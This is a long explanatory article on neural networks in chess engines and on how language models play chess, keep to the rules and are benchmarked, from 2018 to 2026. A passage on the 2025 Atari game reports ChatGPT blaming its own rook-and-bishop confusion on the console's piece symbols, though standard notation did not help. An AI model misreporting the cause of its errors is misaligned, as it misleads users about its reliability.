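Large networks like these would be too slow for an engine that examines tens of millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. In 2018 Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer, invented a small network for such engines called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers later adapted it for Stockfish, and it became part of the engine's code on 6 August 2020.

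NNUE saves time because a move changes only a few inputs. The first layer of the network adds up a contribution from each piece on its square. Suppose one of these sums is 12.0, and the knight on g1 contributes 0.3. If a knight on f3 contributes 0.9, the sum after Nf3 is 12.0 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 12.6. The program gets this result without adding up the other pieces again, just as it can update a transposition-table key without going through the whole board. It fully recalculates only the small layers that follow. King moves require more calculation because, in the original design, the contributions also depended on where the player's own king stood.

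Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests of the network against the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 quick games on one processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on eight threads, the gain was 89.5 points. Both versions used the same search and rules, so these tests isolate the effect of the evaluation far better than a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish could.

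The network improved Stockfish even though it slowed the engine down. In *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Copeland put the new version's speed at more than 50 million positions per second, about half that of the old one. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version with NNUE. Its developers test versions with pairs of games, in which each version plays both colours from the same opening. They announced that they expected version 12 to win at least ten times as many pairs as it lost against version 11.

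These results also weakened an argument from the AlphaZero paper. Silver and colleagues had suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search can pass one large error back to the current position. That risk is real, but a fast network inside an alpha-beta search was still stronger than the evaluation experts had written by hand.

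The first networks learned indirectly from those experts, because they trained on scores from earlier versions of Stockfish, which combined human chess knowledge with search. For a time, Stockfish still used the hand-written evaluation for some positions. The developers removed it in the summer of 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to a passage from Stockfish's documentation in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on Lichess. Some of that gap may reflect neglect, since the developers had focused on the network for three years. Stockfish kept its move generator and alpha-beta search.

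### A network that plays without search

Since a network can learn from the results of a search, it might be able to play without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this with a 270-million-parameter transformer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

The training data came from ten million human games played on Lichess in February 2023, which contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken one computer about 8,864 days.

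The network takes a position, written in a form of FEN, and one move. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal parts and gives a probability that the move's winning chance falls in each. The program uses these probabilities to calculate an average winning chance. To choose a move, it lists the legal ones with ordinary chess code, runs the network once for each, and plays the one with the highest average. The network never evaluates an illegal move, so the program needs no mask.

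The program reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz, or very fast games, on Lichess. Bhaskar and colleagues give 2730 as the blitz rating of the median grandmaster on the site. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the result.

However, its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People often resign in lost positions, while programs play on, so the network can still make a mistake. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. And few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

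The network receives only a FEN record, which omits earlier positions, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time. The researchers added code that checks for this and sets the move's winning chance to 50%, but the network still cannot account for an opponent's ability to force a repetition later.

The network's other weakness appears when it is winning easily. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so the network cannot distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The 2895 rating therefore reflects some help from Stockfish, though only in positions that were already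 won.

Search still made a large difference in the researchers' own tournament. AlphaZero's value network scored 1992 without search, and the full program scored 2470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela, the figures were 2418 and 2858. The 270-million-parameter network reached 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that supplied its training data. Even this network depends on search indirectly, because Stockfish searched more than 15 billion times to produce that data.

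### What the networks replaced

| Program | Learned | Written by programmers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and Leela | move probabilities and position values | the rules throughout the search, and the search itself |
| MuZero | the same, plus the effects of moves inside the search | legal moves in the actual position, the actual board, game results and the search |
| Stockfish since 2023 | position values | the rules and the search |
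| DeepMind's 2024 network | the value of each move | legal moves and the check for repetition |

In all these programs, networks took over judgements that nobody can state exactly, such as how much a safe king is worth. Programmers still coded the rules for the moves actually played, because the rules of chess are short, known exactly and quick for a computer to check. MuZero learned much of what the rules do, but DeepMind kept the mask that blocks illegal moves where an error would have meant playing one, so MuZero doesn't show that a network could safely replace the rules.

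A program with a mask can also have a perfect record of legal play even if its network has learned the rules poorly. In the example above, the network gave half its probability to an illegal castling move, but counting illegal moves in the program's games would not reveal this. To find out how well a network has learned the rules, researchers have to examine its probabilities before the mask is applied, or remove the mask.

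### The strongest engines in 2026

Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. The new version won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Leela, Stockfish's main rival, learned to judge positions largely by playing against itself. A strong Leela network rescored all of the hundreds of billions of positions used to train Stockfish 19's network.

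In November 2026 the engine testers at CCRL rated Stockfish about 3650 on their list for slower games, the highest of any engine running on ordinary processors. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the time limit as 15 minutes for every 40 moves, adjusted to the speed of a particular Intel processor. This rating cannot be compared with the 4103 they gave Stockfish 18 for Fischer random chess.

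Stockfish has won every TCEC season since its loss to Leela in 2020. In the final of season 29, which ended in April 2026, it beat Reckless, an engine by Arseniy Surkov, 59–41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Reckless took the place in the final that usually went to Leela. Stockfish played with a development version from March, so the match is weak evidence about version 19. Stockfish also won the rapid and bullet (one-minute) championships that Chess.com held for engines in 2026.

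Besides changing the network, Stockfish 19 checks positions, FEN records and commands more strictly. If any of these is invalid, the program now reports a critical error with the reason and shuts down.

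## Language models that learned chess from text, 2020–2024

The networks in Stockfish and Leela receive the exact position, and ordinary code gives them the legal moves. A language model that continues a game record has to work out where the pieces stand from the list of moves, and it can produce an illegal move unless someone adds a filter. From 2020 on, researchers and hobbyists tested how well next-token prediction could work under these conditions.

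### GPT-2 and the first filters

According to *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020), Shawn Presser and Gwern Branwen were the first to apply GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to chess. Presser and Branwen added a filter that removed invalid moves. Noever and colleagues then further trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 2.8 million games in PGN, the text format for whole games.

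Noever and colleagues' model wrote complete games with recognisable openings, but about 10% of its moves were illegal. One game in the paper follows a standard line of the Sicilian Defence for eight moves. White then captures on e6 with a rook, although neither rook can reach that square, and four moves later Black's king captures its own bishop. For live games against people, the researchers used a chess library to remove illegal moves. They found that the model played strongly early on and more weakly later. Opening positions recur in thousands of recorded games, while most later positions are new.

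### Testing whether a model tracks the pieces

A model could play good openings from memory alone, so the next step was to test models on positions they had never seen. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a small model from scratch on up to 200,000 games. They wrote the moves in UCI notation, with one token for each square, so f1b5 became two tokens.

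This notation let the researchers test how well the model tracked the board using only a prompt, the text that a model is given to continue. They supplied the moves of a game followed by a single square, such as f1, and looked at the token to which the model gave the highest probability. If a bishop stands on f1, the answer g1 suggests that the model did not track what kind of piece is there, because bishops do not move sideways. The answer g2 suggests that it did not track the pawn on g2. The researchers took the test positions from 51 to 100 plies into the game and left out pawn moves.

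The model trained on the largest training set named a legal destination 97.7% of the time when given the piece that the player moved, and 91.9% of the time when given another piece that could legally move. The researchers also trained a version on games in which some moves included a letter for the piece, so that they could prompt it with a letter, such as N for knight, and check whether it named a square holding that piece. This version located the pieces correctly in 99.6% to 100% of cases.

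The errors changed as the training set grew. This table counts them in 1,000 prompts about the piece that moved next.

| Training games | Wrong kind of move for the piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The model quickly learned to keep track of a single piece. It improved more slowly at handling blocked paths and checks, which depend on several pieces at once. It did worst when the king was in check and the prompt specified another piece to move. Even with the largest training set, it got 16 of 33 such prompts wrong when the specified piece was not the one the player had moved. Recorded games contain few examples of pointless but legal replies to check, so the model may have copied common replies without learning the general rule.

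### ChatGPT and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

General language models get no such specialised training. By 2023, many videos showed OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT playing chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes their premise as ChatGPT confidently making impossible moves while a person plays along for comedy. In the summer of 2023, the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT lost to the beginner level of Chessman Elite, a chess computer from the 1990s.

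In September 2023, people noticed that another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played far better. It was a completion model, which continues a text, while ChatGPT's models were trained further for conversation. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini connected it to Lichess, and it beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game without making an illegal move. He thought it played like a person. In one game it sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked threatening but did not work.

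*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports the most careful measurements from that month, taken from 878 games with four OpenAI models on a budget of $100. The prompt for the completion models imitated the record of a world championship game won by Magnus Carlsen, followed by the moves so far. Acher estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1750 Elo, roughly the level of a club player, using approximate ratings for weakened versions of Stockfish. The model could play complete legal games even after strange openings, which memory of recorded games can hardly explain. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, produced an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, and its games lasted 12 moves on average.

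By Acher's count, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct failed to give a legal move at some point in 70 (16%) of its 439 ordinary games against Stockfish. In most of these cases, its output was not a chess move at all.

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---:|
| "1-0", meaning that White has won, or the fragment "1-" | 53 |
| A promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
| The start of a comment | 5 |
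| A complete move that was illegal | 6 |

The model had Black in all but one of the games that ended with "1-0", so the text could be read as a resignation. Acher checked 48 of these games with Stockfish. White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other four were unclear. The prompt may have encouraged this ending, because its header already gave the result as 1-0. The unfinished promotions may have come from Acher's limit of five or six tokens per answer. Complete but illegal moves ended only 1.4% of the games, so the failure rate depends heavily on what one counts as a failure.

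These failures also make it unlikely that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, as some people suspected. An engine would not interrupt a game by producing the first word of a comment instead of a move.

### Why chat models played worse

Acher found GPT-4 and the chat version of GPT-3.5 much less reliable, and concluded that training for chat had made the models worse at chess. But Acher had to prompt the chat models differently, sending the game as a series of messages, because they tended to answer a bare game record with explanations. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt format.

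In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight tested a wider range of models against Stockfish on a low setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model received the same instructions to play as a grandmaster, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. If an OpenAI model gave no legal move in ten attempts, Dynomight's program chose one at random, so the results are better evidence of playing strength than of the ability to make legal moves.

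Many open completion models also failed, so the lack of chat training could not be the whole explanation. Training data probably mattered too. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included PGN games, but only those of players rated 1800 or higher. This would help explain why OpenAI's models stood out, although OpenAI did not give the same information about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

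A week later Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to Willison, the two prompt changes that helped most were including three examples of a game record with a valid next move and having the model repeat all the moves so far before giving its own, which turned the game back into a continuous record. GPT-4o had evidently kept much of its chess skill through chat training, but the usual prompts did not bring it out.

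Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave ten chat models 1,000 puzzles, each as a FEN line instead of a game record. GPT-4o solved 50.1% and answered with an illegal move in 12.7%. At the other extreme, Mixtral, an open model, solved 0.9% and gave illegal moves in 83.2%. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Kagi's published sample prompt asks for White's best move although the FEN line has Black to move.

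Kagi also had the models play Connect Four, where they did very badly, and concluded that they could not reason in any sense of the word. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. In the printed example, GPT-4o applied the rules wrongly to a position it had described correctly. It listed the contents of every column, including one where its opponent had stacked three pieces, and then wrote that playing in that column would not block any immediate threat.

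### Prediction leaves room for illegal moves

A language model gives each possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of token i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

Since e^z is always greater than zero, every token gets some probability, however low its score. Castling is illegal in the sample position from the first section. Suppose a model treats each move as one token and scores exd6 at 5, Qxd5 at 2 and castling at −1. The three probabilities are about 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.24%. If the software draws a move at random according to these probabilities, it will castle illegally about once in 420 tries.

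Training lowers the probability of illegal moves only indirectly. For each position in a game record, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move played. If White played exd6, this adjustment does not distinguish between an illegal move and a legal one that White did not choose. The model learns the difference over many games, because players sometimes choose the other legal moves but almost never make the illegal ones. In a new position, the model has to generalise from the positions it was trained on.

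If each move in a game is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n moves are all legal is p^n.

| Legal moves | Chance of 40 moves with no illegal one |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.8% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

If errors were independent, a model could make only about one illegal move in 4,000 to finish 99% of 40-move games without one. In practice, errors are more common in unusual positions, which makes some games much riskier than others. The share of games without an illegal move can therefore be higher than the average error rate would suggest if errors were independent.

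Software can avoid chance by always taking the most probable token. In the example above, it would play exd6 every time. But it will still play an illegal move if the model gives that move the highest probability. Toshniwal and colleagues scored only the most probable token, and Acher mostly used the setting that selects it, yet both found illegal moves.

### Rewarding legal moves

One remedy is to make legality part of the training. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mixture of Masters* with ten small chess models, each trained on one grandmaster's games. Before the change, the models completed 78% to 87% of their games against Stockfish's weakest level without an illegal move. If a game takes 60 moves, this means roughly 99.6% to 99.8% of their moves were legal.

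The researchers used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. For each position, a model proposed eight moves. A legal move earned 1 point, and badly formed text lost 1 point. A well-formed but illegal move earned 0.5 minus the share of characters that would have to change to make it legal. For example, Nf6 in a position where only Ne6 is legal would have one wrong character out of three and would earn about 0.17. The program then raised the probability of the moves with above-average rewards.

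After training with the reward, nine of the ten models made fewer illegal moves, but none became fully reliable. Most also won slightly fewer games and drew more. The average score of the five best models fell from 64.1% of the points to 63.6%. With a legal-move mask alone they scored 77.1%, and with both the mask and the reward they scored 77.5%. Frisoni and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, but nearly all the gain came from the mask. The models had only about 50 million parameters and were trained with the reward for only 6,000 steps, so larger models or longer training might do better. Even then, the reward could only make illegal moves rarer, because softmax never sets their probability to zero.

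### Looking for a board inside the network

A model that plays legally in new positions might do so by keeping track of the board internally. Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of Othello moves. Most of the training games consisted of random legal moves. Because these moves were not chosen for their quality, the best prediction spreads the probability over all the legal moves.

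To look for an internal board, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train on the numbers inside the network. For chess, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a linear probe. While the model processes a game, each of its layers produces a list A of 512 numbers. For each square, the probe has a table W with 512 rows and 13 columns, one column for each of the twelve kinds of piece and one for an empty square. It computes

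P = softmax(A · W)

and the largest of the 13 values in P is its answer. The probe adjusts W on games where the true position is known, and Karvonen then tests it on other games. The probe can only form weighted sums, so it could not reconstruct the board from the raw moves by itself. If it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the work.

Li's team could read the board from Othello-GPT only with a nonlinear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Because the network predicts moves for both sides, this representation lets it treat them alike. But Li's team had poor results when they trained the network on about 130,000 games between people. Karvonen suspected that this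 was too little data and trained chess models on 16 million games from Lichess.

The larger of Karvonen's two models had 50 million parameters and read PGN one character at a time. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but 99.8% of its moves were legal and it won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level, rated about 1300. By the tenth move, each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data. Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), notes that a model of this size could reach that level after one day of training on four graphics cards.

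The probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly. A probe on a network with random parameters got 74.7%, because many squares are empty or hold the same piece in most games. Each position has 64 squares, so an error rate of 0.4% means about one wrong square in every four positions. The probe therefore got at least 74% of complete positions right, and more if several errors fell in the same position. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei has since proposed an algorithm by which such a network could calculate the board from the moves.

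### Changing the internal board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model's moves depend on its internal board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece on that square from the network's internal numbers. He left the game record in the prompt unchanged. If the model relies on its internal board, it should play as if the piece were gone.

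He tried this in 5,000 positions and drew five moves in each.

| 16-layer model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the change | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| After the change | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is strong evidence that the internal board affects the model's moves, though the change might only have discouraged the model from moving that one piece. The other column helps to rule this out. After the change, 14.6% of the moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal with the piece removed, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone. In those moves, another piece moved onto or through its square. The change also blurred the positions of nearby pawns, which may account for some of the remaining illegal moves. Similar changes to Othello-GPT gave almost perfect results in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's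 Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024).

Karvonen's model also estimated how strong the players were, because this helps predict their moves. When games began with 20 random moves, it won 16.7% of them. Adding a pattern associated with strong players raised this to 43.2%. The model had apparently been predicting the moves of weak players, although it was capable of better ones. This may also be why people put Carlsen's name in their prompts, but Acher's results with other headers leave it uncertain whether that particular name helps.

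### Where the internal board breaks down

PGN marks every check with a plus sign, and a model can learn to rely on that sign instead of working out the check from the board. A blogger called Prince describes an experiment on an eight-layer chess model trained, like Karvonen's, on about 16 million games. When the researchers deleted the plus sign from positions with a check, the internal features that normally indicated check mostly stayed inactive, and the model had a nearly 40% chance of predicting an illegal move. Deleting the sign did not move any pieces, so a program with a complete internal board and the rules of chess would not have needed it.

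Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. In chess, for example, once White has brought out both knights, a model should allow the same moves whichever knight came out first.

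Their main example was a set of models trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. Almost every turn these models proposed was possible, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that do not exist, and the models often made mistakes when they had to take a detour. The team also tested two Othello models, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Both nearly always predicted legal moves, but only the first did well on the consistency tests.

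These results are consistent with Karvonen's. His probe shows that the positions of the pieces can be read from the network in ordinary games, and his changes show that the model uses them. Vafa's team did not test his chess model, but their work shows that a model can make legal moves at a high rate while its internal picture of the world is inconsistent. The missing plus sign shows that a chess model can have a usable internal board and also rely on shortcuts that fail when the notation changes.

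### What a legal or illegal move shows

A language model might make one legal move by luck, but a long run of legal moves in new positions is hard to explain unless the model keeps some record of where the pieces are. Such a run doesn't show how complete the record is, because ordinary games rarely test unusual cases.

An illegal move does not prove that the model has no internal board. If the software draws tokens at random, it may pick an illegal move even though the model gave a legal one the highest probability. An output may also count as illegal because the token limit cut off a promotion, or because the model ended the game where a person would have resigned. When the most probable answer is a complete illegal move, the type of move can hint at the cause. A bishop moving sideways suggests that the model misidentified the piece, while a normal bishop move that exposes the king suggests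 that it failed to account for an attack.

Pairs of games that reach the same arrangement of pieces by different moves can test whether a model uses more than the pieces' locations. In the sample position from the first section, exd6 is legal only if Black's pawn has just come from d7. A model that gives exd6 the same high probability when the pawn has come from d6 is not using part of the game state, even if it correctly represents where every piece is.

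## How well general language models play and keep to the rules, 2025–2026

### An Atari program and a knockout tournament

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, reported that ChatGPT had lost to *Video Chess*, a program that Atari released in 1979 for its 2600 console. Caruso ran the program in an emulator at the beginner level. ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. Its replies attributed the errors to the Atari's crude piece symbols, but it did no better after Caruso switched to standard notation. The console's 128 bytes of working memory are enough to store the position exactly. One informal game is weak evidence of playing strength, though researchers were finding the same kinds of mistakes in larger tests.

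Two months later Google and its data science competition platform, Kaggle, opened Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. It began with a knockout tournament for eight general models, in matches of four games. The models received only text and had no chess engine or list of legal moves. A model that tried an illegal move got up to three more attempts, and lost the game if they all failed. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games against OpenAI's reasoning model o3 under this rule, each within a few moves. o3 won the tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final.

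By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on Game Arena, a benchmark Google helps run, and Google reported a large gain over its Gemini 2.5 models. Google also added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, to the benchmark because chess players can see everything on the board. Chessbenchllm, a separate leaderboard, also shows a large gain in chess. It rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 345, below the 400 it gives a player that picks moves at random, and Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 with high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model write more intermediate text before it answers. Between the two models, the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt rose from 92.8% to 99.7%.

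### Can a language model beat random moves?

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models, starting with 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random. On every turn, a model could ask for a diagram of the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves. A model lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid reply, or if it exchanged ten messages with the test software without making a move.

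More than ten models scored nothing at all. The table gives the average results of the others.

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to follow the instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |

The random player almost never won by playing chess. Most models without reasoning lost because they broke the harness's rules, and the rest usually shuffled pieces until the game ended in a draw. o3 at medium effort was the only model to win all 30 games. The third row counts every kind of invalid reply as a failure, so it overstates the number of illegal chess moves.

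The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on the website Chess.com, and each level above that adds 125 points. The researchers calculated the rating at which the usual formula would predict a model's actual score. The highest was 758, for o3 at low effort, slightly above the average on Chess.com. They did not rate o3 at higher effort.

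The way the harness presented the task affected scores almost as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3% against the random player in the standard test, counting draws as half. It scored 96.7% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, and it only had to choose a move. By the rating formula, that difference is worth about 400 points. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%. The margin of error is wide with thirty games per setting, and o4-mini may also have done better because the task had fewer options.

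### Legal moves with and without a list

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured legality more cleanly by giving models the same 1,000 positions with and without a list of legal moves. In a further test, called blindfold, a model saw only the moves of the game, presented as a conversation, and had to work out the position itself. These conversations averaged 47 turns.

| Model | Position and legal moves given | Position given | Only the moves so far given |
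|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

The numbers are the share of answers that were legal moves. All five models nearly always picked a legal move when given a list, but only o3 came close to that without a list. The share fell by about half for Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 when they also had to reconstruct the board. Liu and colleagues read the two models' answers and found that both tried to reconstruct it, which became harder as the game grew longer. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, mostly continued from the last move in the conversation as if guessing, which may explain why its share hardly changed.

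Listing the legal moves in the prompt does not guarantee a legal answer the way a mask does, because the model can still write a move that is not on the list. When told to answer without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a legal move in only 80.6% of positions, even though the prompt listed every legal move.

Liu and colleagues ran more than 800 full games. No language model beat Maia-1100, a neural network trained to imitate amateur players, and a few did worse than a player choosing random moves, mainly because they forfeited games. On puzzles that require a whole sequence of correct moves, o3 solved 55.6%, Maia-1100 solved 74.6%, and no other general model solved more than 14%.

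### Puzzles that no model has seen

Because published puzzles may appear in a model's training data, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions generated by a program. The program plays six random moves for each side and lets weakened versions of Stockfish finish the game. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions where only one move was clearly best and the weakened player missed it. The program discards positions where the best move is an obvious capture. A model receives the FEN record, may write up to a million tokens, and scores only if it names the best move.

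When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored less than 40%. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles without an engine.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

The other four ratings come from the US Chess Federation. With 20 puzzles, a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%, so these scores are too imprecise to rank the players. They do show that strong club players and masters also miss many of these moves. The puzzles given to people were slightly harder than the full set, since models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average.

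In October 2026 Epoch AI released version 2 and reran every available model. An outside audit had found that several versions of Claude often used up their tokens before giving a move. This counted as a wrong answer, so version 1 partly measured whether a model finished its answer. The harness now prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut short, and to submit a move immediately when the budget runs out. Ordinary code now compares the answer with the solution, instead of a language model. According to Epoch AI, the new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

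### Ratings and legality in late 2026

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues rated three general models at high reasoning effort. Each played 32 games in total against eight engines of different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 on the Lichess scale, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. The median FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster, has a Lichess blitz rating of 2470. By the standard formula for rating errors, 32 games leave a margin of at least about 120 points either way, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain.

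The researchers also asked the models to predict how play would continue from 1,000 positions in human games. Gemini's first move was sound in 89.0% of them, meaning it reduced the expected winning chance by less than 10%. But every move in its predicted line was sound in only 63.0%. Sol's figures were 86.8% and 61.5%.

Chessbenchllm covers newer models. It supplies the FEN record, a diagram, all the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning. A model that gives an illegal move may try again once, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. In mid-November 2026 the list included these results:

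| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | Legal at first attempt | Games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 99.7% | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2124 | 100.0% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 98.2% | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 98.7% | 23 |
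| o3 | 1334 | 99.2% | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 86.9% | 204 |

The list covers GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Ten general models, some at several levels of effort, ranked above Maia-1900, a stronger relative of the network that no model could beat in ChessArena. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the best model without reasoning more than three years after its release.

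If errors were independent, a model with 99.5% legal moves would finish 82% of 40-move games without an illegal attempt, and one with 98.2% would finish 48%. Many games with an illegal attempt can still continue because the model gets a retry. Gemini 4 Argon made no illegal moves in six games, but that is too few games to show that it never makes one.

Models usually make fewer illegal moves when they reason more. GPT-5's moves were 91.2% legal without reasoning and 100.0% legal at medium effort, in 22 games. But a model can follow the rules and still play badly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, at high effort, had the same legality rate as o3 but a rating about 650 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 made only legal moves in its four games and lost all of them.

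### Why the same model has ratings of 1149 and 2201

*ChessBench* (2026), a paper written in July by Anthropic's model Claude, quotes a rating of 1149 for Gemini 3.1 Pro from a leaderboard of the same name and calls this novice or casual strength. Bhaskar and colleagues rated the same model 1,052 points higher, at 2201, which on Lichess would suggest a strong club player.

The rating scale may explain part of the gap. Three players that appear in both ChessArena and chessbenchllm show how large this effect can be.

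| Player | ChessArena | chessbenchllm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random legal moves | 1524 | 400 |
| o3 | 1948 | 1334 |
| Maia-1100 | 2220 | 1628 |

ChessArena starts every player at a rating of 1500, whereas chessbenchllm fixes the random player's rating at 400. The random player's ratings on the two lists differ by 1,124 points and Maia's by 592, so subtracting a constant from one list will not convert its ratings to the other's scale.

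Different rating scales cannot fully explain the disagreement between the benchmarks, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by only 30 points on ChessBench, but on chessbenchllm it leads by more than 1,500, whichever effort levels one compares. A different starting point would move both models' ratings by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Penalties for illegal moves could account for some of this. ChessBench calculates a coherence score by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained one. If each of those games counted as a loss, the effect on its rating would depend on how strong its opponents were. Against equally strong players, its score would drop from 50% to about 40%, a loss of nearly 70 rating points. Against players 1,000 points weaker, it would drop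 from 99.7% to 81%, reducing its apparent lead from 1,000 points to about 250.

Reasoning effort can matter even more. On chessbenchllm, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro drops only about 140 points from high to medium, so running it at medium effort on ChessBench would explain little of the gap. The prompt might also contribute to the gap, since it greatly changed o4-mini's results against the random player.

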